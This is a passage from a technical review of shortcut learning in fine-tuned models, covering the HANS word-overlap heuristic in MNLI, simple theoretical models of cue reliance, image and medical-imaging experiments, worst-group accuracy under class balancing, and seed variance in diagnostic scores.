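Utama and colleagues saw RoBERTa-large start relying on the overlap rule within a few hundred steps, while Tu, Bandel and their colleagues saw models stop relying on it over several epochs. All three groups trained on MNLI, so the choice of dataset can't explain the disagreement. The most likely explanation is that they observed different parts of one process. Training first strengthens any easy cue that is right more often than it is wrong. The examples on which the cue is wrong can later reverse this if there are enough of them and training lasts long enough. A model small enough to solve by hand shows how this happens.

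### A classifier that sees only the cue

Suppose every training example has complete word overlap and the classifier uses only that overlap as input. It must then give the same output for every example. Let m be its margin, the log-odds it assigns to "entailment". The probability it assigns to entailment is σ(m) = 1/(1 + e^(−m)), which is 50% at m = 0 and 90% at m = 2.2.

A share q of the examples are counterexamples, on which the right answer is "non-entailment". The average loss is:

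L(m) = (1 − q) ln(1 + e^(−m)) + q ln(1 + e^m)

The first term comes from the examples that support the cue and the second from the counterexamples. Training moves m in the direction that lowers the loss, at a rate proportional to:

−L′(m) = (1 − q)(1 − σ(m)) − q σ(m) = (1 − q) − σ(m)

Supporting examples push m up and counterexamples push it down. At m = 0 the net push is ½ − q, which is positive whenever q is below one half, so even a cue that is right 51% of the time gains weight. The margin then rises until σ(m) = 1 − q, which gives:

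m* = ln((1 − q)/q)

The margin settles where the classifier's confidence matches how often the cue is right, which is at 2.2 if 10% of the examples are counterexamples and at 4.6 if 1% are. With no counterexamples, the margin keeps growing, but more and more slowly. If time is measured as steps multiplied by the learning rate, going from zero to a margin of m in this case takes m + e^m − 1 units, or 8.4 units for a margin of 2 and 57.6 for a margin of 4.

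The classifier's answer depends only on the sign of m. For any q below one half, it therefore has 100% accuracy on consistent examples, 0% on inconsistent ones and a heuristic gap of 100 points. Counterexamples make it less confident but don't change its answers. The model needs a second feature to close the gap.

### How rare examples can teach a second feature

At m*, supporting examples push the margin up and counterexamples push it down by the same amount, q(1 − q), so each group supplies half of the total gradient magnitude, however rare the counterexamples are. At m = 0, the counterexamples supply only a share q. If q is 1%, their share rises from 1% to 7% at a margin of 2, 36% at a margin of 4 and 50% at m*. At m*, each counterexample then pushes 99 times as hard as each supporting example, because the classifier assigns a high probability to the wrong label.

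The two pushes cancel for the cue but add up for a feature that distinguishes the groups. Suppose the model can also use word order, which adds u to the margin of true entailments and subtracts u from the margin of counterexamples. Raising u lowers the loss on both groups. The table shows the push on u while u is still zero.

| Counterexamples (q) | Settled margin m* | Push on u at m = 0 | Push on u at m* |
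|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2.2 | 0.5 | 0.18 |
| 1% | 4.6 | 0.5 | 0.020 |
| 0.1% | 6.9 | 0.5 | 0.0020 |
| 0 | no limit | 0.5 | falls towards 0 |

Rarer counterexamples make the correct feature harder to learn. The training signal for it is weaker, and u has to grow more because the model gets a counterexample right only when u exceeds m. With no counterexamples, the signal fades and nothing corrects the model's reliance on the cue.

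Once u grows, the cue's weight starts to fall. If q = 1%, m = 4.6 and u has reached 1, supporting examples push m up by 0.0037, because the model now gets them right with even more confidence, while counterexamples push it down by 0.0097. So m falls, even though the data and loss function are the same as when it was rising.

The table also shows that this explanation is incomplete. At the start, the push on word order (0.5) is larger than the push on the cue (0.5 − q), so a model that could extract both equally easily would learn word order at least as fast. The cue comes first only because it is easier to extract. If word order reaches the output layer as a signal one-tenth as strong as overlap, plain gradient descent builds up its contribution a hundred times more slowly for the same push, because the weaker signal shrinks both the gradient on its weight and the effect of that weight on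 the answer. Pretraining can make word order easier to extract, which would explain why a BERT model without pretraining stayed at chance on HANS in Tu and colleagues' 20-epoch runs, even though it saw the same counterexamples as the pretrained models.

The hand-worked model leaves out a good deal, so it is a much better guide to the direction of change than to its timing. It treats all examples with the cue as identical, whereas a real network can tell them apart and may memorise the rare ones. It ignores the more than 99% of MNLI pairs without complete overlap, which affect the same weights. It also assumes plain gradient descent. Tu and colleagues used Adam, which rescales each weight's gradient, so a figure like "a hundred times more slowly" wouldn't hold for their models.

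### How many counterexamples MNLI contains

McCoy and colleagues counted the MNLI training pairs that support or contradict each of the three HANS heuristics. For lexical overlap, they found 2,158 supporting and 261 contradicting cases, so q is 10.8% and the cue-only margin would settle at 2.1. The lexical-overlap cases include the subsequence cases (1,274 supporting, 72 contradicting), which include the constituent cases (1,004 supporting, 58 contradicting).

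McCoy and colleagues kept examples of narrower heuristics out of the broader categories in HANS, so its three parts are not nested. Subtracting the narrower counts from the broader ones therefore matches the test better. The last two columns below give HANS accuracy in percent, on consistent and inconsistent examples combined, from the long runs by Tu and colleagues.

| Category, without narrower cases | Supporting | Contradicting | q | m* | BERT-base | RoBERTa-base |
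|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lexical overlap | 884 | 189 | 17.6% | 1.5 | 75.8 | 88.5 |
| Constituent | 1,004 | 58 | 5.5% | 2.9 | 59.1 | 70.0 |
| Subsequence | 270 | 14 | 4.9% | 3.0 | 52.7 | 63.9 |

Both models did best in the category with the most counterexamples and worst in the one with the fewest. Training BERT-base on other datasets at the same time widened the difference, raising the lexical-overlap score to 89.5% but the constituent score only to 61.9% and the subsequence score to 53.1%. Tu and colleagues also link the scores to the number of counterexamples, and suggest that further progress on HANS may need training data that covers the constituent and subsequence categories better.

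This is suggestive, but three categories are a small sample and may differ in difficulty for other reasons. The raw counts also overstate the evidence against the lexical-overlap rule. In 133 of the 261 contradicting cases, the premise contains a negation that the hypothesis lacks, as in "I don't care" and "I care". McCoy and colleagues point out that a model could handle these with another shortcut, predicting contradiction whenever a negation disappears. If all 133 belong to the first row of the table, only 56 of that row's 189 counterexamples require more than this shortcut, about as many as in the constituent row.

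Tu and colleagues counted 727 non-entailment pairs with full overlap, almost three times the 261 that McCoy and colleagues found. Their definitions are worded almost identically, so the difference probably comes from how the programs split and compared text. Contractions may be the cause. A program that splits "don't" into "do" and "n't" would find full overlap between "I don't care" and "I do care", but one that keeps "don't" whole would not. Capital letters don't seem to be the cause, because one of the 261 cases pairs "A subcategory of accuracy is consistency" with "Accuracy is a subcategory of consistency", which counts as full overlap only if the program ignores capitals.

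A looser rule would probably also classify more pairs as supporting, so dividing 727 by a total based on the stricter count would give a meaningless q. By either count, clear counterexamples make up fewer than one in 500 pairs in the full dataset.

McCoy and colleagues also tested the effect of making counterexamples common by adding 30,000 HANS-like pairs, half of them counterexamples, to the MNLI training set. This raises q for lexical overlap from 10.8% to 47% and lowers m* from 2.1 to 0.1, so the cue becomes almost useless. BERT trained on the expanded set did very well on HANS, and its MNLI accuracy went from 84.1% to 84.4%.

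Part of that success came from learning the templates. BERT got every entailed passive wrong when the researchers withheld such examples from the training data. In one such example, the premise is "The authors were supported by the tourists" and the hypothesis is "The tourists supported the authors". They suggest that BERT had learned that a passive premise never entails the hypothesis, because the passives left in the training data were all non-entailments. A model trained on counterexamples that are too similar can learn a new shortcut in place of the old one.

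### Small samples and full datasets

About 262,000 of MNLI's training pairs are non-entailments, and 727 of those (0.28%) have full overlap. A random sample with 512 examples per label has 1,024 non-entailments, so it contains about 2.8 of these counterexamples on average. A sample with 32 per label contains about 0.2 on average, so roughly five out of six such samples contain none. With the stricter count of 261, even the larger sample has only about one on average. These figures quantify the remark by Utama and colleagues that their samples had few or no counterexamples.

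The same calculation, with QQP's 247 clear counterexamples, gives about half a counterexample for a QQP sample with 512 examples per label.

However, clear counterexamples are, on average, just as rare in the full dataset as in a random sample of it, so q alone can't explain why the small samples were harmful. The model does see more different counterexamples in the full dataset. Three sentence pairs can fit almost any rule, including one about a particular word they happen to share, but it is much harder to find a simple rule that fits all 727 without using word order.

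The runs also differed in length. Nine epochs on 1,536 examples took about 1,730 steps, while one epoch on all of MNLI took about 12,300. The short run contains about three counterexamples, each repeated nine times. One full MNLI epoch contains 727 different ones, and over ten epochs each appears ten times. Adding steps without adding counterexamples doesn't seem to help, judging by the runs in which Utama and colleagues added only epochs and by the removal experiments of Tu and colleagues.

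A small sample contains few counterexamples, but it also contains few clear supporting cases. Based on McCoy and colleagues' count, 512 examples per label include about eight entailments with full overlap. That seems too few to make a model answer "entailment" for 100% of such sentences, so it probably learns the rule mostly from pairs with partial overlap, which also tend to be entailments. This would explain why robustness fell as Utama and colleagues increased the sample from 16 to 512 per label. The general trend is faint in a few dozen pairs but clear in 1,536, which still include almost no counterexamples. If so, reliance on overlap should first rise and then fall as the training set grows from nothing to the full dataset.

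### A curve in stages

Taken together, these results suggest a curve with three stages.

| Stage | Reliance on the cue | Who measured it | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | Low, if the model uses a prompt | Utama and colleagues | Step 0 |
| Adoption | Rises quickly | Utama and colleagues | Within the first 120 to 192 steps |
| Abandonment | Falls slowly, where counterexamples suffice | Tu and colleagues; Bandel and colleagues | From one epoch to about ten |

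Utama and colleagues measured the first two stages in one model, but none of the three groups followed a single model through all three. The full curve therefore combines runs with different output layers, batch sizes and amounts of data.

RoBERTa-large appears in both groups of studies, and its results show the largest gap in the evidence connecting them. On the inconsistent lexical-overlap pairs, it scored below 10% after fine-tuning on 1,536 examples but 81.4% after one epoch on all of MNLI. If the model also adopts the rule when trained on the full dataset, it must do so and then largely drop it before the first epoch ends, a period neither study examined. Alternatively, the strong early dip may never occur when the training data are this varied. Testing a prompted RoBERTa-large on HANS every hundred steps or so through its first epoch on MNLI would settle this.

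The evidence for the turning point is better in BERT-base, which learns more slowly. Bhaskar and colleagues found that the parts of the network that detect overlap were already in place just before HANS accuracy began to rise, so that model's late gains did follow a period of reliance on overlap.

The third stage should be missing when the training data contain no counterexamples. The card game studied by Jin, Lin and their colleagues fits this prediction. When every training prompt used the same rule, out-of-distribution accuracy showed no lasting recovery late in training. When Lin and colleagues varied the rule, the varied rules acted as counterexamples, and both models learned to follow the prompt.

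### Why the easy cue comes first

The hand-worked model assumes that the cue is easier to learn than the correct feature. Two theoretical papers derive a simple cue's early advantage from how networks train, but both concern small networks that start from random weights.

Yang, Dziugaite and colleagues (2024), in *Identifying Spurious Biases Early in Training through the Lens of Simplicity Bias*, analysed a network with two layers, two labels and a squared-error loss. Very early in training, such a network behaves almost like a linear model. They proved that the cue's contribution to the output then grows in proportion to:

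t · ‖v_s‖² · (n₁ − n₂)/n

Here t is the number of steps, ‖v_s‖ is the strength of the cue in the input, n is the number of training examples, and n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of examples that carry the cue with one label and with the other. The difference n₁ − n₂ plays the same role as ½ − q in the cue-only classifier. The correct feature's contribution follows a similar formula, with its own strength and the full number of examples in its class. Since n₁ can't exceed that number, the cue contributes more than the correct feature only if the cue is stronger.

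A second theorem applies slightly later in training and depends on how noisy the two features are. If the classes are balanced and counterexamples are rare enough, the correct feature contributes at most about √2 · R_s/R_c to the output on examples that support the cue, where R_s and R_c are the noise-to-signal ratios of the cue and the correct feature. If the cue is ten times cleaner than the correct feature, this limit is about 0.14, compared with a target output of 1.

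Yang and colleagues saw this early dominance in a small image network trained on handwritten digits, where most pictures of a given digit had the same colour. Up to the second epoch, the output depended almost entirely on colour. Their theorems cover only this early period, so they can't show whether the network later becomes less dependent on colour.

LaBonte and Muthukumar (2026) followed the process further in *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model*. Each input in their setting is a list of d numbers, each +1 or −1. The correct label is +1 if the first two numbers differ and −1 if they match, a rule known as exclusive or (XOR). Neither of these numbers predicts the label by itself, so the network has to combine them. The third number is the shortcut. It equals the label except in a share λ of the examples, so λ is the same quantity as q.

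If λ is small enough, the network provably relies entirely on the shortcut. As d grows, its accuracy approaches 100% on examples that support the shortcut and 0% on counterexamples. This holds even after roughly as many steps as the network would need to learn XOR without the shortcut. The proof requires λ to shrink faster than 1/log d, a wide enough network, small starting weights and large batches. It also requires new random examples at every step, so the network can't memorise its training data.

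The proof divides training into phases. In a very short opening phase, the network's two layers align so that both favour the shortcut, whose weight then grows exponentially. The XOR feature grows at a similar rate but from a much smaller starting point. Active suppression comes in the last phase, which takes up most of the run. The network is by then so confident on the examples that support the shortcut that they produce hardly any gradient, and counterexamples are too rare to compensate. The same thing happens in the hand-worked model when the push on u falls towards zero.

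If λ stays constant as d grows, the outcome can change. The shortcut's growth equation then has a balance point at a margin of ln((1 − λ)/λ), which is the m* of the cue-only classifier. In simulations with d = 100 and ten neurons, the shortcut's weight rose and then fell when λ was large enough, and several neurons picked up the XOR feature around step 500. With λ at 10%, the XOR feature stayed suppressed throughout the plotted run.

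LaBonte and Muthukumar also worked out an idealised version with one neuron, in which the XOR feature starts very small and the shortcut is already at its balance point. The XOR feature then grows exponentially at the rate:

R(λ) = 2λ(1 − λ) · ln((1 − λ)/λ)

The factor 2λ(1 − λ) is the push on u at m* from the earlier table. If the XOR feature starts at a size of 0.01, it overtakes the shortcut after about 13 units of time for λ = 10%, 59 for 1% and 404 for 0.1%. In this simplified setting, any constant share of counterexamples is eventually enough, but it takes very long when they are rare. There is still no proof for a full network with constant λ.

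The theory partly fits the fine-tuning results. The simulated networks kept the shortcut after learning XOR, much as BERT still detects overlap after it stops relying on it. But the simulated networks used separate neurons for the two features, whereas Bhaskar and colleagues found that BERT's more robust answers depend on its overlap-detecting heads. Pretraining is another major difference, and probably part of the reason BERT learns from counterexamples that make up a tiny part of MNLI while the simulated networks failed with 10%. BERT already has some knowledge of grammar, but the simulated networks had to build the XOR feature from nothing. The theorem explains why an easy cue can crowd out a harder feature, but it doesn't predict how long a pretrained language model will take to recover.

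### Two tests with images

With images, researchers can control exactly how often a cue indicates the correct class. In *Early Cue Precision Shapes Visual Shortcut Learning in Controlled Cue-Manipulation Benchmarks*, Park, Lee and colleagues (2026) laid a texture over photographs from CIFAR-10, a dataset with ten object classes, and varied how often the texture matched the object. They then tested the networks on pictures in which the texture and the object belonged to different classes.

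Researchers first trained two networks on pictures whose texture indicated the correct class only 10% of the time, the rate expected by chance. On pictures where the object and texture conflicted, the networks named the object 30.5% of the time and the texture's class 6.8% of the time. The researchers then fine-tuned them on data in which texture was highly predictive of the class. After one epoch, the networks named the object only 4.7% of the time and the texture's class 82.7% of the time. After 48 epochs, they always named the texture's class. Early training without the shortcut gave almost no lasting protection against it, and the networks did not return to naming the object after many more epochs, as one would expect from data with few or no counterexamples.

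In a separate experiment, Park and colleagues kept pretrained networks fixed and trained only a simple classifier on top. The table shows its accuracy on the conflicting pictures, averaged over seven kinds of image features.

| Texture matches the object in training | Accuracy on conflicting pictures |
|---|---|
| 10% | 56.9% |
| 25% | 55.2% |
| 50% | 50.8% |
| 75% | 44.9% |
| 100% | 11.4% |

By far the largest drop comes when the last counterexamples are removed. The classifier performed fairly well when a quarter of the pictures contradicted the texture, but MNLI has a much smaller share of counterexamples, and a texture pasted over a photograph is a cruder cue than word overlap.

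Medical images provide a less artificial case. In *Shortcut or Overlap?*, Sharma (2026) fine-tuned part of RETFound, a model pretrained on photographs of the retina, to detect glaucoma. The shortcut is age, since glaucoma is more common in older people. Sharma measured reliance on it as the correlation between the model's glaucoma score and the patient's age in eyes without glaucoma. Sharma measured ordinary performance by AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen eye with glaucoma gets a higher score than a randomly chosen eye without it.

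| Dataset | Eyes | AUC before → after | Correlation with age before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| PAPILA | 420 | 0.826 → 0.827–0.837 | 0.26 → 0.47–0.50 |
| ODIR-5K | 6,713 | 0.827 → 0.910–0.912 | 0.11 → 0.15 |

The ranges cover three runs with different random seeds. In PAPILA, healthy patients are younger than those with glaucoma, so age is a strong cue. Fine-tuning on PAPILA nearly doubled the correlation with age but barely changed AUC. In the larger dataset, where age is only weakly linked to glaucoma, fine-tuning raised AUC by more than eight points and increased the correlation only slightly.

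The contrast is clearer when Sharma compares the AUC on all eyes with the AUC on pairs of patients of similar age, where age can't help. During fine-tuning, this difference grew from 0.04 to about 0.10 on PAPILA but stayed at about 0.01 on ODIR-5K, so the improvement on ODIR-5K didn't depend on age differences between patients.

The contrast between PAPILA and ODIR-5K resembles the one between small samples and the full MNLI dataset, but it doesn't establish which factor matters most. As Sharma notes, the two datasets differ both in size and in how strongly age correlates with the diagnosis. Training length also differed: with batches of 16, PAPILA's 15 epochs come to about 300 steps, and ODIR-5K's 8 epochs come to about 2,700.

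## When long training memorises the rare examples

Counterexamples weaken a shortcut only if the model learns something from them that also works on new examples. A network with 100 million weights can instead memorise each one by its particular wording. Its training loss then falls just as far, but its answers to new examples don't improve and may get worse. So extra epochs can help or harm even when the training data contain counterexamples. Most of the evidence comes from research that scores models separately on each group of examples.

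### Groups and worst-group accuracy

A group is a set of examples that share both a label and a value of the cue. Worst-group accuracy is the lowest accuracy in any group:

worst-group accuracy = min over groups g of (accuracy on g)

In MNLI, researchers in this field usually study negation words in the hypothesis, such as "never", rather than word overlap. The three labels, each with or without a negation word, make six groups. The group sizes in the table come from *The Group Robustness is in the Details* (LaBonte, Hill and colleagues, 2024) and are for a training set of 206,175 pairs. The accuracies come from *Just Train Twice* (Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues, 2021) and are for a BERT model fine-tuned in the ordinary way.

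| Label | Negation in hypothesis | Training pairs | Test accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contradiction | Yes | 11,158 | 94.5 |
| Contradiction | No | 57,498 | 77.0 |
| Entailment | Yes | 1,521 | 80.4 |
| Entailment | No | 67,376 | 86.1 |
| Neutral | Yes | 1,992 | 67.9 |
| Neutral | No | 66,630 | 81.8 |

Of the pairs with a negation, 76% are contradictions, and the other 3,513 are counterexamples. The model's accuracy was 82.4% on average but 67.9% on the worst group. It clearly used negation as a cue for contradiction, since a negation raised its accuracy on contradictions by 17.5 points and lowered it on neutral pairs by 13.9.

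CivilComments is a collection of online comments that a model must classify as toxic or non-toxic. The cue is a mention of an identity, such as a gender, race or religion. In the training data, 16.4% of the comments that mention an identity are toxic, compared with 7.9% of the others.

| Label | Identity mentioned | Training comments |
|---|---|---|
| Toxic | Yes | 17,784 |
| Toxic | No | 12,731 |
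| Non-toxic | Yes | 90,337 |
| Non-toxic | No | 148,186 |

The labels here are very uneven. A model that classifies every comment as non-toxic has 89% accuracy on the training comments but a worst-group accuracy of zero.

### The collapse under class balancing

Class balancing is a common remedy for uneven labels. It gives each label equal influence on training. LaBonte and colleagues compared three versions. Subsetting discards examples of the common label until both labels have the same number. Upsampling keeps all the data but draws examples of the rare label more often, so that an average batch is half toxic and half non-toxic. Upweighting leaves the batches unchanged and multiplies the loss on examples of the rare label.

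They fine-tuned BERT-base on CivilComments and an image model of similar size on two sets of photographs, CelebA and Waterbirds. In CelebA, the model must tell whether a celebrity is blond, and the cue is gender, because only 1,387 of the 162,770 training photographs show blond men. In Waterbirds, the model must tell water birds from land birds, and the cue is the background. They ran each experiment with three seeds and no early stopping, training for 20 epochs on CivilComments and CelebA and 100 on Waterbirds.

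On CivilComments and CelebA, worst-group accuracy collapsed during training under both upsampling and upweighting. By the end, these methods did no better than training without any balancing. Subsetting did not follow this pattern and gave the best result on CelebA, 74.1%.

LaBonte and colleagues plot the collapse as curves. Earlier results collected in *Towards Last-layer Retraining for Group Robustness with Fewer Annotations* (LaBonte, Muthukumar and Kumar, 2023) give a rough idea of its size. The table shows worst-group accuracy in percent.

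| Training | CivilComments | CelebA |
|---|---|---|
| No balancing, end of run | 59.1 | 44.5 |
| Upsampling, end of run | 61.4 | 67.2 |
| Upsampling, stopped early | 78.9 | 76.8 |

The last two rows differ by 17.5 points on CivilComments and 9.6 on CelebA. The early-stopped figures come from other researchers, who also tuned their settings, so these differences don't show a fall within one run. The CelebA figures also vary a lot between seeds, with standard deviations of 5.6 and 7.7 points. But the 2024 experiments trained on CelebA for about three times as many steps as the 2023 ones, and upsampling did even worse in them.

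Subsetting avoids the collapse but can discard rare examples. Waterbirds has 3,682 land birds and 1,113 water birds, so subsetting discards about 70% of the land birds. Only 184 land birds appear over water, and subsetting leaves about 56 of them, which lowered worst-group accuracy. On CelebA, subsetting keeps all the blond men and raises their share of the data from 0.9% to 2.9%.

The researchers also tried a compromise, discarding some examples with the common label and upsampling from the remaining data. On CivilComments, the best version kept three non-toxic comments for every toxic one and reached 77.6%, better than any of the three standard methods.

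### How often each example comes up

LaBonte and colleagues believe that the models overfit to the smaller group within the rarer label because balancing gives each example in that group so much weight. CivilComments has 238,523 non-toxic comments and 30,515 toxic ones, a ratio of 7.82 to 1. The paper gives 7.85, apparently from rounded percentages. Balanced batches contain equal numbers of toxic and non-toxic comments, so each toxic comment appears 7.82 times as often as each non-toxic one.

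If an epoch draws as many comments as the dataset contains, each toxic comment appears about 4.4 times per epoch and each non-toxic one about 0.56 times. Over 20 epochs, a toxic comment appears about 88 times and a non-toxic one about 11 times. By the same calculation, each image of a blond man in CelebA appears about 67 times. Ordinary training would show every example 20 times.

Memorisation would also explain why the benefit of balancing disappears. As in the hand-worked classifier, an example's push is proportional to one minus the probability the model assigns to the right label. A toxic comment with a weight of 7.82 has a push of 3.9 when that probability is 50%, but only 0.008 when it reaches 99.9%. An unweighted non-toxic comment at 90% has a push of 0.1. Once the model has memorised the toxic comments, their extra weight hardly matters. Liu and colleagues note that methods of this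 kind need early stopping or a strong penalty on large weights.

Repetition can't be the whole explanation, though. Upsampling on Waterbirds shows each water bird about 215 times in 100 epochs, far more often than it shows each toxic comment in CivilComments, without a similar collapse. The content of the examples probably matters too. The features that identify a water bird are fairly consistent across photographs, whereas toxic comments vary widely and people disagree about which ones are toxic. Memorising a doubtful label is more likely to mislead a model about new comments than memorising a clear one.

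In *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining*, Hill, LaBonte and colleagues (2025) balanced MNLI's six groups because its labels were already balanced. Worst-group accuracy collapsed when they upweighted the small groups, and they attribute this to giving too much weight to noisy examples. They don't report a collapse on MNLI from upsampling, even though the two methods have the same effect on average.

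The size of the weights may explain the difference. In *Group Robustness Under the Microscope*, a master's thesis from the same research group, Zhang (2025) says the weight is usually inversely proportional to group size. An entailment with a negation would then count 44 times as much as one without. With batches of 32, about four in five batches would contain no entailments with a negation, and in the rest, one or two of them would cause a sudden large update. Upsampling instead puts about five pairs from each group into every batch, so the updates are much steadier.

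This result limits how far the earlier arithmetic about counterexamples applies. In the hand-worked classifier, giving a counterexample 44 times the weight has the same effect as finding 43 more like it. A real network can memorise the one example, but 43 new ones would be much harder to memorise. Nguyen (2022), in *Improved Group Robustness via Classifier Retraining on Independent Splits*, notes that group DRO, a method that trains directly on the group with the highest loss, can similarly overfit small groups without strong regularisation.

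### Evidence that the worst group improves

Just Train Twice, Liu and colleagues' method, relies on an apparently opposite pattern. It first trains an ordinary model for a limited number of epochs and collects the training examples that this model gets wrong. It then trains a second model on the full dataset, with those examples repeated several times. The idea is that a briefly trained model fits the examples on which the cue works and fails on many of the others, so its errors can be used to find the counterexamples without anyone labelling the cue.

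This worked well on Waterbirds. Water birds on land made up 1.2% of the training data but 19.1% of the collected errors, and the errors included 87.5% of all such birds. Worst-group accuracy rose from 72.6% to 86.7%. On MNLI, worst-group accuracy rose from 67.9% to 72.6%, while average accuracy fell from 82.4% to 78.6%.

On Waterbirds, the method worked best when the first model trained for 40 to 60 epochs and did worse with much shorter or longer runs. A model that trains for too long may fit every training example, which leaves no errors to collect. The method therefore assumes that long training can fit the rare examples, but it doesn't strictly require accuracy on new examples of the same kind to improve.

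LaBonte and colleagues nevertheless say it assumes that worst-group accuracy starts low and rises during training, and in 2023 they found the reverse on CivilComments. They compared two ways of choosing examples for further training of the output layer. On CivilComments, worst-group accuracy was 65.8% with the examples that an early checkpoint got wrong and 79.1% with those on which the early and final checkpoints disagreed most. On MNLI, the early checkpoint's errors worked slightly better, at 73.3% against 70.7%. The 2024 follow-up traced the decline on CivilComments to upsampling, so the assumption may still hold with a suitable form of balancing.

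In the original experiments, Just Train Twice raised worst-group accuracy on CivilComments from 57.4% to 69.3%. Those scores use 16 overlapping groups, two for each of eight identities, so they aren't comparable with scores on the four groups above.

An image study gives clearer evidence that long training can help. *Are Vision Transformers Robust to Spurious Correlations?* (Ghosal, Ming and Li, 2022) reports results for a small vision transformer fine-tuned on Waterbirds without class balancing. Average training loss was close to zero by epoch 20, but loss on the birds with the wrong background kept falling until about epoch 40. Counterexample loss lagged in a similar way in the MNLI runs by Tu and colleagues. Average test accuracy stopped rising around epoch 30, while accuracy on test birds with the wrong background rose until about epoch 50 and then stayed level.

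By epoch 50, the model had trained 50 times on each of the 56 pictures of water birds on land, but it had learned something that worked on new pictures. Pretraining seems to be a large part of the reason. This model, pretrained on 12.8 million images, reached a worst-group accuracy of 85.5%. A model with the same architecture but only 1.3 million pretraining images reached 46.7%, although the two pretraining runs also altered their images in different ways.

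The number of distinct counterexamples also matters. Ghosal and colleagues removed increasing shares of the 56 counterexamples before fine-tuning. With 90% removed, a convolutional network's accuracy on the worst group was close to chance. The transformer also became less robust, but more gradually.

### Telling memorisation from generalisation

To tell the two apart, researchers need to measure accuracy at several checkpoints, both on counterexamples from the training set and on counterexamples the model has never seen.

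| Training counterexamples | Held-out counterexamples | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Low accuracy | Low accuracy | The model hasn't learned from them yet |
| Rising | Rising | It is generalising |
| Near 100% | High and steady | It has fitted them and generalised |
| Near 100% | Falling | It is memorising |

High training accuracy on rare examples doesn't show that a model will classify new ones correctly. Ghosal and colleagues fine-tuned six models on Waterbirds, and five reached 100% training accuracy in every group, but the worst-group test accuracy of those five ranged from 75.1% to 89.3%. A rise in both training and test accuracy on counterexamples can also mislead if the model, like BERT-base on HANS, is mostly giving the counterexamples' label more often.

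The MNLI runs by Tu and colleagues match the second row during the first ten epochs, and the vision transformer moved from the second row to the third. For CivilComments, LaBonte and colleagues don't report training accuracy by group, but we can bound it using their final training loss of about 0.001. With two labels, each wrong answer has a loss of at least ln 2, or 0.69, so an average loss of 0.001 allows at most about one error in 700 comments, or 390 in the whole training set. Even if all of those were toxic comments, the model would still be right on almost 99% of the toxic comments in its training data. Its accuracy on the worst group of new comments had meanwhile collapsed, which matches the last row.

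In 2023, LaBonte and colleagues tested this more directly. They took BERT models that had finished training on CivilComments and retrained only the output layer, using class-balanced batches. Retraining on comments the model had already trained on barely changed worst-group accuracy, which went from 60.2% to 61.9%. When they instead held back 5% of the training comments and retrained on those, it reached 80.7%, though another table in the paper gives 77.9% for retraining on held-out comments. The held-out comments helped much more despite being far fewer, presumably because the model hadn't already memorised their labels.

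### Low worst-group accuracy without the cue

Worst-group accuracy can fall because the model gives one label less often, even if it doesn't rely more on the cue. The table shows invented accuracies for one earlier checkpoint and two possible later ones.

| Group | Earlier (%) | Later, fewer "toxic" answers (%) | Later, more use of the cue (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-toxic, no identity | 90 | 97 | 97 |
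| Non-toxic, identity | 86 | 94 | 60 |
| Toxic, no identity | 78 | 60 | 60 |
| Toxic, identity | 80 | 62 | 92 |
| Worst-group accuracy | 78 | 60 | 60 |

Worst-group accuracy falls by 18 points in both cases. Comparing groups with the same label shows how much the cue matters. At the earlier checkpoint, the model classifies 10% of non-toxic comments as toxic when they don't mention an identity and 14% when they do, a gap of 4 points. The gap is 3 points at one later checkpoint and 37 at the other.

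The real CivilComments results look more like a change in how often the model answers "toxic". In the 2023 study, the worst group was toxic comments that mention an identity, where the cue points to the right answer. A model that relied more on the cue should have done better on that group. The group is also the larger of the two toxic groups, which fits poorly with the proposed cause of the collapse.

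Results from retraining the output layer support the same conclusion. When LaBonte and colleagues retrained it on a larger set of held-out comments without balancing, worst-group accuracy was 57.6%. Balancing the two labels raised it to 80.4%, and balancing all four groups raised it slightly more, to 81.8%. Almost all of the improvement therefore came from balancing the labels, which requires no information about identities. Average accuracy was 87.1% after label-balanced retraining, compared with 92.0% after ordinary training. This difference would be expected if the model now called more comments toxic, including some that weren't.

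The cue still had some effect. LaBonte and colleagues compared accuracy between groups with the same label in models trained with the best balancing method. The gap was largest among non-toxic comments, where the models were less accurate on comments that mentioned an identity.

The network also retained much of what it had learned after worst-group accuracy collapsed. Hill and colleagues took a CelebA model that upweighting had left with very poor worst-group accuracy and retrained its output layer with balanced labels. It then did about as well as the best model trained with balanced labels from the start. Such retraining didn't help on MNLI, where the labels are already balanced. In the 2023 results, worst-group accuracy was 64.7% after retraining with balanced labels and 70.8% with balanced groups, so the cue itself accounts for more of the problem there.

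## What a diagnostic score from one checkpoint can show

Most published diagnostic scores come from a single checkpoint, usually the last. Such a score depends partly on chance and partly on when training stopped. Either can shift a HANS result by more than a new training method typically improves it.

### Variation between identical runs

*BERTs of a feather do not generalize together* compares 100 BERT-base models fine-tuned on MNLI for three epochs. The models differed only in random seed, which set the starting weights of the classifier head and the order of the training examples. Their MNLI accuracy ranged from 83.6% to 84.8%, and any two models gave the same answer to 93.1% of the examples on average. But on the inconsistent lexical-overlap part of HANS, their accuracy had a mean of 28% and a standard deviation of 12 points. The table splits that part by grammatical construction.

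| Construction | Lowest (%) | Highest (%) | Mean (%) | Standard deviation (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prepositional phrase | 4 | 76 | 41 | 18 |
| Subject and object swapped | 0 | 66 | 19 | 17 |
| Conjunction | 12 | 72 | 45 | 15 |
| Relative clause | 9 | 67 | 33 | 14 |
| Passive | 0 | 4 | 1 | 1 |

Results ranged most widely across runs on premises with prepositional phrases, such as "The judge behind the manager saw the doctors", which doesn't entail "The doctors saw the manager." A researcher with only one run could have concluded that BERT almost always fails on this construction or that it usually succeeds. Every run failed on passives, though, so a single run would have been enough to show that failure.

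The overall HANS score is steadier, mainly because averaging hides the variation. The inconsistent lexical-overlap examples make up a sixth of the set, so a 12-point change there moves the total by only 2 points. In *The Curse of Performance Instability in Analysis Datasets*, Zhou, Nie and colleagues (2020) fine-tuned BERT-base with ten seeds and found a standard deviation of 1.5 points on HANS, compared with 0.24 on MNLI.

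They also worked out why a test with 30,000 examples is so noisy. Let Cᵢ be 1 if the model gets example i right and 0 if it doesn't. The variance of the accuracy over N examples is then:

Var(Acc) = (1/N²) Σᵢ Var(Cᵢ) + (2/N²) Σ_{i<j} Cov(Cᵢ, Cⱼ)

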